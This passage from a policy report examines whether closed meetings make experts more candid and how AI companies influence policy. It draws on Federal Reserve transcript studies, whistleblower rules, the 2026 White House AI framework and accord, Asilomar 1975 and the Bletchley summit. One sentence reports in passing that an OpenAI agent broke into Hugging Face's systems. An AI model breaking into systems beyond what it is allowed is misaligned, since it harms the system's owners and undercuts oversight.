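Gardner and Woolley searched every transcript from 1978 to 2007 for words and phrases that people use when they give reasons. About 14 per cent of sentences contained one before publication began and 19 per cent afterwards. But the rise had started when Greenspan became chairman in 1987. After they controlled for the chairman and other conditions, publication had no significant effect on the amount of reasoning. This is some evidence that members did not stop arguing their case, although a count of reasoning words cannot detect objections that members kept to themselves.

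The most recent study, *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026), covers 347 meetings between 1970 and 2008. It again finds that disagreement with the chairman fell after 1993, by about ten percentage points from 29 per cent among governors and by much less among regional presidents. Yet it estimates that publication made members more likely to recommend the right policy overall. In its model, members who want to look competent and unbiased suppress their personal leanings towards high or low interest rates, so some of the disagreement that disappeared had come from bias.

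This estimate depends on a model that sorts the economy into booms and recessions and defines the right policy for each. In the model, secrecy led to better recommendations during booms, and publication led to better ones during recessions. The study does at least show why the number of objections is a poor measure of a meeting's quality. For example, an AI company's representative who stops repeating the company's position will disagree less often but is quite possibly being more honest.

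Publication also made the regional presidents more responsive to unemployment in their own districts. Iaryczower and colleagues thought this might happen if the presidents partly serve local interests. Company staff who speak on the record may likewise stay closer to their employer's position, since the employer can read what they said.

### Where the disagreement went

Greenspan also predicted that members would settle matters one to one before the meeting and use the meeting to announce positions. Swank and colleagues argue that this happened, citing the memoir of Laurence Meyer, a governor from 1996 to 2002. Meyer wrote that Greenspan visited the governors before meetings to explain which way he was leaning. Later, the governors talked the day before meetings, in what Meyer called "a much truer give-and-take". The regional presidents did not take part in these conversations, and the disagreement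 they voiced fell much less than the governors' did.

Meyer joined three years after the transcripts came to light and could not say from experience whether governors had talked less before meetings in earlier years. Calomiris (2020) contends that members now negotiate embarrassing disagreements outside the meeting, and the voting record fits this argument. The paper notes that governors cast only 4 of the 76 dissenting votes between 1994 and 2013. They cast nearly half of the dissenting votes between 1957 and 2013.

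Private conversations before the meeting cannot explain all of the change. When Hansen and colleagues excluded every governor except Greenspan from their analysis, the main results became stronger, so the regional presidents seem to have changed how they spoke in the meeting itself.

Members did not record all their disagreement in the vote, even when they expected privacy. Meade (2005) found that between 1989 and 1997, voting members voiced disagreement on interest rates 11.8 per cent of the time but formally dissented only 7.5 per cent of the time. Non-voting members voiced disagreement 19.3 per cent of the time.

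Dissent could also hurt members inside the room. *How Monetary Policy Is Made* (Howes, Dordal i Carreras and colleagues, 2025) studied transcripts from 1966 to 1990 and found that members who dissented had less influence on policy at later meetings. Secrecy could not have protected them from this, because the other members had heard them dissent.

### Committees in the laboratory

Experimenters can vary the rules while holding everything else constant, and they know what each participant privately believed. In *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*, Fehrler and Hughes (2018) gave committee members private information of varying accuracy and a reason to look well informed. The members discussed a decision and voted under one of three levels of transparency. Transparency made the committees worse at combining what their members knew, both in discussion and in voting.

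Renes and Visser (2018) tested a different kind of openness by varying what outsiders learned before judging committee members' ability. In some versions the outsiders saw only the committee's decision, and in others they also received statements about how confident the members were in it. The committees followed Visser and Swank's model, in which conflicting private information means that at least one member has low ability. Without the statements, decisions were worse and the outsiders' judgements were less accurate. Renes and Visser found limited evidence that members deliberately formed a united front.

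The findings of the two experiments are compatible. Committees may do best if they argue in private and then tell outsiders how sure they are. An AI workshop could do this by keeping the discussion closed and reporting how confident participants were in each conclusion.

Laboratory experiments on committees leave out much of what matters at a real meeting. A participant's reputation hardly outlasts the session, and nobody can be fired for an answer. Participants also get their private information from the experimenter, so they have not signed a contract to keep it secret.

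### How AI meetings differ

FOMC members all received the same staff forecasts and mainly disagreed about what to do. At a meeting on frontier AI, the most valuable contribution may be a fact that only one company knows, such as a failed safety test. The Federal Reserve studies measured objections, questions and topics, which are only part of candor. None measured whether members admitted damaging facts about their own institutions.

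FOMC members also set interest rates directly and met eight times a year. A workshop participant may never see the others again, and any effect on policy depends on an official acting on the advice months later. This makes *p* small in the condition above, so even a modest personal downside may keep someone quiet.

The timing was different too, because FOMC members expected outsiders to read their words after five years, while a reporter at an AI summit can publish a remark within minutes. The Federal Reserve evidence is therefore a weak guide to how people behave in front of the press, but it is more relevant to a meeting that keeps a full record for later release.

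The finding about newcomers probably applies best to AI meetings. Junior researchers have reputations to build, and some may hope to be hired by others in the room. An organiser who wants to hear their doubts could collect them in writing before the senior participants speak. Greenspan's habit of speaking first gave every other member a position to conform to, whether or not there was a transcript.

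### Why withholding names may not free company staff

The Chatham House Rule forbids participants from naming a speaker, but it does not release anyone from a contract. An employee who has promised to keep test results confidential breaks that promise by describing them, whether to a closed workshop or to a newspaper. The employer is less likely to find out about the workshop, unless a colleague is present or the details identify the speaker.

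In an invented example, a safety researcher values a better decision at 100 points and sees a 10 per cent chance that speaking up will bring it about, so the expected benefit is 10 points. Public exposure would do the researcher 15 points of harm, and the employer's anger would do 20. Both are certain at an open meeting, so the total harm is 35 points and the researcher stays silent. A closed meeting keeps the researcher's name from the public, but if a colleague is there, the employer might have a 60 per cent chance of finding out. The expected harm is then 12 points, and the researcher still stays silent. Without the colleague, the chance might be 30 per cent and the expected harm 6 points, so the researcher would speak. In cases like this, an organiser achieves more by separating colleagues than by hiding names from the public.

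In 2024, AI company staff complained publicly about restrictions on what they could say. That May, journalists revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI then said it would not enforce these terms. In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies. Ordinary whistleblower laws gave them little protection, because those laws mostly cover illegal conduct and many of the risks were not yet regulated.

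The signatories asked companies to stop banning criticism about risk and to let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation. They also wanted protection for employees who went public after other routes had failed. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. This suggests they feared their employer, although a letter about such fears would naturally attract people who had them.

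California has since given some of these employees legal protection through its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026. The act bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees, or using contracts to silence them, for reporting a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel for such reports.

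The protection is narrow in two ways that matter for expert meetings. It covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who notices a problem may not be protected. It also covers only reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with the power to act, which excludes a workshop of academics and rival companies. Even if a federal official attended, the speaker would also be disclosing the information to everyone else in the room.

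The European Union's general whistleblower rules were due to cover breaches of its AI Act from August 2026. These rules also favour reports to the employer or the authorities, and protect public disclosure only under certain conditions. An employee with serious evidence of danger may therefore be safer reporting it to a regulator than raising it at a confidential meeting. An organiser can tell participants this beforehand and ask companies to state in writing which subjects their staff are free to discuss.

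### What nobody has measured

No published study compares what the same people said at open and closed AI meetings. No one has published a full transcript of a closed meeting on frontier AI, or an anonymous survey of what company staff held back at one.

An organiser could run a basic, inexpensive test of whether confidentiality makes experts more candid. Participants would be randomly assigned to two groups with the same task, and only one group would be told that the notes would name speakers. The other would be told that they would not. Observers could count the questions, disagreements and admissions in each group. An anonymous questionnaire could then ask participants whether they had withheld anything relevant, and whether they worried most about the public, their employer or the others in the room.

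One workshop would have too few participants to show whether the rule matters. Suppose that 3 of 15 people in the unnamed group and 8 of 15 in the named group admitted to holding something back. Even if the rule made no difference, a gap at least that large would arise about one time in eight. Organisers who run several meetings a year could ask the same questions each time and pool the answers.

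## Invitation lists, private drafting and industry influence

Even a candid meeting can mislead officials if most of the guests want the same outcome. Frontier AI companies have a lot of money at stake in what governments decide next, which creates a risk of capture. Capture can also happen at open meetings, but it is harder to detect when meetings are closed.

### How companies can influence a meeting

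The guest list is the most obvious influence on what officials learn from a meeting. Officials who hear only from AI companies may learn exactly how much a safety test would cost a developer, but little about how skipping it could harm everyone else. The agenda matters too, because participants in a meeting on how to test models quickly before release will probably not discuss whether companies should release certain models at all.

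Companies also hold most of the data on their own systems. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal paper, points out that policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn to the dominant technology companies for expertise, though these companies have their own interests at stake. A company can benefit from this without lying, by describing a safeguard that worked and leaving out one that failed. Officials who run no tests of their own may never notice the omission.

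Whoever writes the first draft has an advantage because everyone else responds to its wording. If the draft makes audits voluntary, a participant who wants compulsory audits has to argue for a change, while one who prefers voluntary audits can stay silent.

Some influence comes from relationships that outlast the meeting. Companies hire former government staff, help pay for government posts and invite officials to dinners. An official who hopes to work for a company may treat it leniently without being asked.

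### What policy experts say about capture

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, asked experts which of these methods AI companies were using in the United States. They count industry influence as capture only if it leads to a policy that harms the public interest.

The researchers held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes in January and February 2024. They spoke to one current and one former congressional staffer, five academics and other researchers, and people from ten think tanks, advocacy groups and foundations, four of them in Europe. They did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. The interviews were anonymous so that people could talk in more depth, which is also the usual argument for closed meetings.

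| Channel of influence | What companies do | Interviews that raised it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer officials towards certain problems, standards or arguments | 15 of 17 |
| Advocacy | Lobby through private meetings, dinners and events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influence researchers through funding, jobs and computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold information or release it selectively | 9 |
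| Status | Rely on the prestige and apparent expertise of executives | 7 |
| Media capture | Influence coverage through sponsorship, joint events and connections | 7 |

The interviewees worried mainly that companies' influence would lead to weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed companies using regulation to hold back competitors, although public debate often focuses on that danger. Most did not think that the industry had already captured American AI policy. Birhane, Angius and colleagues are much more alarmed in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*. They identified 249 instances of capture mechanisms and want policymakers to treat the problem as an emergency.

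The counts show which channels experts considered important, not how often those channels changed a policy. The interviewers also gave people a list of possible channels, which may have prompted some answers. Company staff might have described the same dinners and briefings differently.

Wei and colleagues add that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. This complicates the case for confidentiality, because a company may well say what it really thinks in a closed meeting, which may be that officials should drop the rule.

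### The Senate's AI Insight Forums

In September 2023, Chuck Schumer, then majority leader of the US Senate, began a series of private meetings called the AI Insight Forums. Guests at the first forum included Elon Musk and the heads of Meta, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia. Company executives were the largest group, but Schumer also invited union leaders, civil rights advocates and Deborah Raji, a researcher who audits AI systems. More than 60 senators attended but could not question the guests directly, and journalists had to wait outside.

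Senator Elizabeth Warren objected to letting technology billionaires address senators in private, and Senator Josh Hawley refused to attend. Wei and colleagues report a more specific concern about access, that Schumer's top aide had left to become a policy executive at Microsoft, then the only company with two representatives at the first forum. The timing looks bad, but Microsoft was also one of the largest AI investors and might have had two seats anyway.

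The organisers held eight more forums by December, on subjects such as elections, copyright and work. They published participants' names and many written statements, but no transcripts. In May 2024 Schumer and three other senators published a roadmap for AI policy. They recommended spending at least $32 billion a year on non-military AI innovation and left most decisions about regulation to Senate committees. Several civil society groups replied with a "shadow report" in which they accused the senators of favouring industry.

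A plan with a lot of money and few binding rules would suit AI companies, but it could also reflect that Congress often fails to agree on regulation and that research funding is popular with both parties. Without a record of the discussion, outsiders cannot tell whether senators rejected the unions' proposals, ignored them or lacked the votes to pass them.

### The EU code of practice

The European Union drafted its code of practice for general-purpose AI much more openly. The voluntary code sets out how developers can comply with parts of the EU's AI Act, and signing it makes it simpler for them to show that they comply. The European Commission's AI Office started the process in September 2024, and nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part. Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs led the drafting, published three drafts for comment and delivered the final text in July 2025.

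Companies that develop the models also attended separate workshops with the chairs. In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained that this gave the companies privileged access. Other participants mostly contributed through written comments and very large online meetings in which few people could speak. The AI Office had announced the workshops in advance and said it would share minutes with the other participants, but access was still unequal because a company could explain its objection to the drafters and answer their questions on the spot.

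The published drafts let outsiders see what changed. The third draft, from March 2025, moved large-scale illegal discrimination from the risks that companies had to assess to an optional list. Members of the European Parliament and civil society groups protested. The change is consistent with the complaint about industry influence, but it does not show what was said in the workshops, and the chairs may have had other reasons.

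OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the final code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. These refusals suggest that the providers did not get everything they wanted, although a company can weaken a text and then decline to sign it.

### The White House meeting of 4 August 2026

The Trump administration published much less about its plan for reviewing frontier models. In May 2026 it shelved a planned executive order on the subject. Semafor reported that Musk, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks had persuaded the White House to call it off, and that OpenAI had supported the order. On 2 June President Trump signed an order directing officials to write a voluntary framework by 1 August. The framework would let developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release.

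On 4 August officials went through the finished framework with staff from invited companies, which included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that the White House did not intend to publish the text and that companies it had not invited still did not know what it contained. According to Semafor, officials nevertheless told the guests they would hold a public event to promote the framework.

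Some companies may have helped edit the rules. Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) says that the White House shared a draft and industry sent back changes. But on the morning of the meeting, Semafor reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not yet seen details. Both accounts could be true if companies commented on an early draft and then waited for the final version. Guests at the meeting could not photograph or scan the document, so even they had to rely on memory afterwards.

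People who had heard the briefings described the contents to reporters. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) says the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. The framework excludes open models, which anyone can download and run. During the review, companies would have to limit their own employees' access to the model and log who used it. The final copy contained no process for publicly reporting incidents, a gap that drew attention after an OpenAI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

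On paper, the exemption for open models left the invited developers of closed models with obligations that many of their uninvited rivals escaped, so it doesn't look simply like large companies writing rules to burden small ones. But Nolan reports that some open-model companies fear customers will prefer "government-approved" closed models. Nvidia, whose chief executive Jensen Huang favours open models, did have staff at the meetings. Without the earlier drafts, outsiders can't tell who asked for the exemption, or whether a company got a rule on incident reporting removed.

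Secrecy also put uninvited companies at a practical disadvantage, because a developer that had not seen the framework could not easily decide whether to submit a model or prepare for a review. Stan (2026) makes this argument in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* and notes that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview.

Objections came from across the political spectrum. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the plan a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, which criticises large technology companies, said the public could not judge the tests or see who was shaping the framework. In September more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked for the framework's release (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). The text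 was still secret on 6 October, when *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) described another attempt to get answers.

### The accord of 29 September 2026

Eight weeks after the August meeting, Trump hosted technology executives for lunch at the White House. In *白宫AI闭门会，史上最贵一桌饭，马斯克、黄仁勋左右护法*, 汤 (2026) used a seating plan posted publicly on Truth Social, Trump's social network. The plan showed Musk, Huang, Zuckerberg, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, the heads of Google and Microsoft, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and executives from several chip and software companies. 汤 mentions no guest from a union, university or civil society group.

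OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and Trump posted the text that evening. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes a one-page pact that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called the pact morally binding. It originally had no penalties or deadlines and mentioned future laws or regulations only vaguely.

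Zuckerberg appears to have started the project and written the first draft. In *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (2026), Gold traced the idea to a conversation at the previous week's state dinner for Xi Jinping. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, adds that Zuckerberg was sitting next to House Speaker Mike Johnson. Zuckerberg then talked to Huang and circulated a draft before the lunch, while Huang gathered support from other guests. Politico's sources called Zuckerberg the chief architect, and two of them said Huang and administration officials also helped shape the text. Meta declined to comment to Politico. Microsoft and Amazon attended the lunch but did not sign.

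The evidence of industry influence is stronger here than in the other three cases, because several sources independently describe a company head drafting the safety commitments that his own company would sign. The resulting voluntary pact was also closer to Huang's position than to those of some other company heads. Huang had said that he wanted no new AI laws, whereas Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called for heavier regulation.

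It may also have been what the president already wanted. Trump had written five days earlier that AI policy should stay exactly where it was, so a draft with compulsory audits might have had no chance, no matter who wrote it. To show capture, a critic would need evidence that the administration would otherwise have adopted something better for the public.

The guests looked more united in public than they had been in private. *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei’s AI warnings at the White House* (Stan, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that Huang and other executives questioned Amodei about his public warnings just after they had agreed to sign. Amodei replied that it was important to be honest. The executives then stood together around Trump outside the White House.

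If this report is right, people at the closed meeting did disagree frankly, but about how frank Amodei should be in public. Amodei still told reporters that day that the technology "has very real risks", according to *Read the deal* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). A less powerful guest, such as a start-up founder who needs Nvidia's chips, might have been more careful after a conversation like that.

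### Reasons to invite companies and keep some matters private

Officials need companies' knowledge. A policy brief from Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, argues that only people close to frontier development may be able to anticipate some new risks. Governments also struggle to match the salaries that companies pay specialists. A regulator who refused to meet developers might require tests that do not work, or miss a danger that engineers have already seen.

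But a company can supply this knowledge without writing the rules. Its staff could present test results, answer questions and comment on a draft written by officials or independent experts. The EU's drafting process worked roughly like this, apart from the extra workshops, but at the White House in September the companies supplied the text.

Security may justify some secrecy too. A detailed test of a model's hacking skills could help attackers, and a developer that knew the questions could train a model to pass. Trump's June order provides for classifying the government's tests of such skills. Security is a good reason to withhold test questions and results, but a weak reason to hide how a developer can tell whether the framework covers its model. The White House did not respond when Semafor asked for its reasons. A Semafor columnist suggested a more innocent explanation, that the review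 process was so new that there was little to hide yet.

Private talks can also lead to public commitments that grow stronger. Both Zuckerberg and Amodei described the accord as a start. On 3 December 2026, according to Reuters, the White House said that the six signatories, with SpaceX now in place of its subsidiary xAI, had agreed to create internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January 2027. The deadlines make it much easier to check whether the companies do what they agreed to, but the audits may not be demanding, since the companies hire the auditors themselves.

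### Business influence in open consultations

If secrecy were the main cause of capture, business should have much less influence when anyone can take part and read what others submit. American agencies consult this way before they issue new rules. They publish a proposal and must consider written comments from anyone, most of which are public.

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected 13,698 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They removed duplicates from mass campaigns and analysed the 2,664 comments that were long enough to contain much substance. Businesses wrote 709 of these, or about 27 per cent, more than any other type of commenter. Trade associations, which usually represent businesses, were counted separately, so industry's total share was larger.

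Individuals, however, wrote most of the comments the agencies received. The researchers excluded 10,452 comments as too short, and individuals had sent 8,327 of those, or 61 per cent of all comments received. So although the consultations were open to everybody, businesses ranked first mainly for the detailed comments that officials are likely to find useful. Writing a detailed comment takes time and expertise, which companies can pay for.

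At equal length, comments from universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as those from businesses. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Tran and colleagues conclude that the industry probably does not use its information advantage through public comments alone.

That conclusion is limited because the study counted citations and did not measure influence. A company's most valuable information may be an unpublished test result, which it can describe without citing anything. Companies that already talk to officials in private may also put less effort into written comments. Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual businesses, so companies may leave some of the careful argument to the associations.

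Earlier studies reviewed by Tran and colleagues reached different conclusions about whether comments change rules. The first studies found little sign that business had too much influence. Later work with more data, by the political scientist Susan Webb Yackee and others, found that businesses and other well-resourced commenters had a disproportionate effect on final rules. But a study of 854 rules issued between 2017 and 2023 found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments from well-resourced groups but rejected them.

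Organisations with money and staff therefore still have an advantage in open consultations, but it is visible. Researchers could count who wrote to the agencies and check their sources, which nobody can do for the White House meeting of 4 August.

### Closed doors and unbalanced guest lists

Critics often object to private meetings and unbalanced guest lists together, but the two problems need different remedies. Suppose an official asks 12 guests whether developers should need a licence to train the largest models. Nine work for AI companies and oppose it, and three are independent experts who support it, so the official hears 75 per cent opposition. A live broadcast would not change that figure, although it would let outsiders notice the imbalance and send in objections. Replacing three company guests with independent experts who support licensing would reduce opposition to 50 per cent,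 even if the meeting stayed private.

If the August framework had been published, a small developer could have learned how to prepare for a review, but it would still have had no say in the rules. An invitation to the meeting might have given the developer a say without telling the public anything more. American law on advisory committees accordingly treats balanced membership and public access as separate requirements.

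The Senate forums show that a fairly mixed guest list does not resolve concerns about industry influence if nobody can see how organisers used what they heard. The September accord's text and guest list were public, but its participants came overwhelmingly from industry and government. Critics made a similar complaint about the guest list at the Bletchley summit, even though that event had a large press room. Because the four cases also differ in their politics and subject matter, they cannot show whether a lack of transparency or an unbalanced guest list does more damage.

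Neither remedy covers lobbying that happens outside meetings, such as the appeals that stalled the executive order in May or the dinner conversation that led to the accord. Governments could require officials to disclose such contacts. One of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed expected this to help only slightly, and most doubted that transparency rules would be enough to restrain industry influence. They were more hopeful about giving civil society groups access before anyone has written a draft.

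## Press and public access, from Asilomar to the AI summits

Journalists at a meeting can report what participants said and who was missing, but they do not choose the guests or the agenda. At the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, 16 reporters sat through the scientific debate. The AI summits since 2023 have admitted far more journalists but kept them out of most of the working discussions.

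### What reporters saw at Asilomar

Researchers make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. In July 1974 a committee led by Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, asked scientists worldwide to postpone some of these experiments, because altered microbes might carry antibiotic resistance or cancer genes. Berg and several colleagues then organised a conference at Asilomar, from 24 to 27 February 1975, to decide how the work could resume. Donald Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) reconstructs the conference from tapes, archives and interviews. His account is detailed but not neutral, because he later ran the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American agency that turned the conference's conclusions into rules.

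About 150 people took part, nearly all of them molecular biologists, and Berg settled the final list. The organisers also invited 16 journalists, from outlets including the New York Times, Nature and Rolling Stone, who all agreed to file nothing until the conference was over. When participants noticed the reporters' microphones on the first day, they allowed the reporters to record for their own use but not for broadcast. The organisers also taped the sessions for an archive, and no speaker used the right to have that recording stopped.

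The reporters saw a disorderly argument. James Watson, a co-discoverer of DNA's structure, called for an end to the moratorium he had helped start, and Maxine Singer, an organiser, asked what had changed in six months. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist, made one panel's members admit that they had little experience with epidemic germs. On the last morning someone shouted that his group's carefully prepared statement had "been prostituted". Berg put the text to a vote just before lunch. Stanley Cohen, whose experiments had helped found the field, objected that he could not support something without seeing the wording. Four or five people voted against the text.

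Several of these details survive because Michael Rogers of Rolling Stone put them in a book. The organisers had decided not to publish the proceedings, so for most readers the journalists' accounts were the record. The organisers of an earlier Asilomar meeting, held in January 1973 on the hazards of tumour viruses, did not invite the press but published edited proceedings. Readers could therefore learn who had made an embarrassing remark even though no reporter had been in the room. In one exchange, a Yale scientist remarks that five or ten deaths might be a small price for the lives that cancer research could save, and Watson replies that the dead could easily be people with no connection to the work.

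At the 1975 conference, much of the important drafting happened outside the sessions. Berg's committee spent the last night writing the provisional statement, and the National Academy of Sciences reviewed the final version before it appeared in June. The embargo also left critics very little time to respond. Reporters could not publish until the afternoon of 27 February, and the next day a new NIH committee adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. Most newspaper readers had probably not heard of the debate before its outcome took effect.

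Senior scientists at Asilomar insulted one another with recorders running, which suggests that many of them were not very inhibited by the press. Andrew Lewis, a much less prominent NIH virologist, refused to sign his panel's report and submitted his own minority report asking for stricter precautions. A day later the panel amended its report to endorse more containment, and everyone signed. But nobody held a similar conference without journalists for comparison, and few of the participants had an employer with commercial secrets to protect.

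### Berg's defence and the narrow agenda

In a 2008 essay for Nature, Berg argued that the journalists had helped to protect the legitimacy of the result. They had watched the scientists quarrel and change their minds, and were free to criticise all of it, so it was hard to accuse the scientists of a cover-up. The first coverage, which Fredrickson describes as generally laudatory and respectful, partly supports Berg. The process may have deserved the praise, or reporters who had spent four days among eminent biologists may have come to see the problem as the biologists did.

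Critics objected less to secrecy than to who made the decision. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) quotes the complaint that "the biologists decided among themselves" which restrictions to apply. In *Taking responsibility*, an essay for the conference's fiftieth anniversary, Hurlbut (2025) argues that this kind of self-government can gain public acquiescence for a time but eventually breeds distrust. On this view, the decision belonged to the public, but reporters could only watch scientists make it.

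The agenda was narrow as well. GMWatch (2025), a site that campaigns against genetically modified food, quotes the historian Charles Weiner, who found that the organisers had excluded human genetic intervention and possible abuses of the research. The conference focused on the safety of the tools, "on the means, not the ends". Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, notes that Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist who campaigned against biological weapons, was absent and could have helped the conference understand that threat. Reporters could describe such gaps afterwards but could not raise questions from the floor for the scientists to vote on.

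The guest list explains some of the gaps. It included four lawyers and at least six scientists from company laboratories, including those of Merck, General Electric and Searle, but no trade union or environmental group. The activist organisation Science for the People sent an open letter demanding public participation and a longer moratorium. Participants received copies on the third day but never formally discussed it. Berg does seem to have invited Jonathan Beckwith, who co-wrote the letter, but he did not come.

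Sheldon Krimsky, who wrote a history of the controversy, thought the organisers could have asked health organisations for nominations and invited environmental and workplace-safety groups. He acknowledged that this risked losing control of the issues. The organisers had three and a half days to reach agreement on experiments, and a debate about altering human beings might well have taken all of that time. But the narrow guest list also left gaps in scientific expertise. Anderson thought the conference had seriously few people who had handled dangerous germs, and the French biologist Philippe Kourilsky regretted the absence of ecologists.

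### The dispute that followed

Press access did not prevent a political fight. Fredrickson describes half a decade of hearings, bills, town meetings and attempts to stop the research in court. Congress passed none of the proposed legal controls, but Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, passed an ordinance in 1977. The city had halted the riskier experiments in 1976 and asked a panel of residents to study them. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* is therefore wrong about cities when it states that none of the legal controls proposed at federal, state or local level became law.

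*Asilomar Goes Underground* finds that other towns around Boston also passed laws on recombinant DNA, even as worries about its hazards faded. Academics resented outside regulation, but biotechnology firms and their investors welcomed it because it made their business more predictable. The scientists at Asilomar, whom the lawyers had warned about regulation, had not expected public involvement to produce rules that industry could accept, as it did here.

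It is hard to know whether a different conference would have avoided the fight. According to *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, a history of the debate in Germany and the United States, genetic engineering was already a familiar and often frightening idea in the press of the early 1970s. A closed meeting could have made the suspicion worse, and a broader one might only have moved the argument into the meeting itself. Shobita Parthasarathy, a scholar of science policy quoted in the Ford School of Public Policy's *Viewing Asilomar from the Global South*, believes that a more inclusive approach would probably have increased public trust in both postcolonial and Western countries. The organisers of a successor meeting at Asilomar in 2025 acted on at least some of this criticism. Making Science Public reports that the meeting brought together 300 people from 25 countries and many disciplines.

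### Bletchley Park, November 2023

The British government planned for about 100 guests at the first AI Safety Summit, which it held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The list it published just beforehand named governments and organisations but not their representatives. About 40 of the organisations were companies or industry bodies, slightly more were universities, research institutes or civil society groups, and none was a trade union. The United States and China both sent senior officials, and Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind attended.

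On 30 October more than 100 organisations and individuals published an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, calling the summit a missed opportunity. The Trades Union Congress, the federation of British unions, coordinated the letter with two campaign groups, Connected by Data and the Open Rights Group. The signatories complained that the summit was closed and dominated by large technology companies, and that it concentrated on remote dangers while people were already losing jobs or loans because of algorithms. Like the critics of Asilomar, they objected to both the guest list and the agenda. Many of the excluded groups took part in the AI Fringe, a public programme of talks held in London that week, which had no role in the official negotiations.

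Hundreds of accredited journalists worked from a media centre away from the discussions. They could follow the opening speeches, including a recorded message from King Charles, and interview delegates who came to talk to them, but they could not attend the eight roundtables on the first day. Four roundtables met in the morning to discuss risks such as misuse and loss of control. The other four met in the afternoon to discuss what developers, governments, international bodies and scientists should do. Because four ran at once, each delegate could attend at most two.

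The British government released the Bletchley Declaration on the first day, while the roundtables were still going on. The European Union and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, had endorsed it. It warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and also mentioned bias, privacy and human rights. Officials had negotiated the text before the summit opened, so the roundtables cannot have influenced it. The journalists and most of the guests did not see how the governments reached agreement or what any government had asked to remove.

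The public got short summaries of the roundtables in the chairs' names. The summary on developers was surprisingly firm, describing companies' safety policies as only a baseline that did not replace the need for governments to set standards and regulate. This is some evidence that the companies did not control the summaries. But the chairs did not report who had said what, so readers could not tell whether the executives had accepted this conclusion, resisted it or stayed silent.

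Some of the civil society guests published their own statement during the summit. They called for regulation to protect the public, with priority for harms that AI was already causing. The statement reached reporters who could not hear the guests speak at the roundtables, and it was one of the few public signs of disagreement among the participants.

On the second day, Sunak met a much smaller group of friendly governments, company heads and experts, without China. The participants agreed to support a scientific report on AI risk, the forerunner of the International AI Safety Report. A chair's statement named the governments and the ten companies that had discussed safety testing, and reported a shared view that governments should have a role in testing models before release. It did not specify which models the companies would hand over, or when. The following April, Politico reported that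 several leading developers had still not given Britain's new AI Safety Institute access to their models before release. Outsiders could not tell whether the companies had broken a promise, because the published text was too vague and they had not heard the conversation behind it.

That evening Sunak interviewed Musk on a stage in London in front of invited guests. Some reporters could watch, but they could not ask questions or follow up on evasive answers. Downing Street supplied the footage, which millions of people could see afterwards.

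### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and Britain jointly hosted the next summit, on 21 and 22 May 2024. National leaders and a few executives, including Musk and the chairman of Samsung Electronics, met by video link on the first evening, and ministers met in person the next day. Because the leaders' discussion was closed and there was no common venue, reporters relied mostly on the hosts' remarks, press briefings and published texts. Civil society had a smaller role than at Bletchley, although a separate public forum took place in Seoul at the same time.

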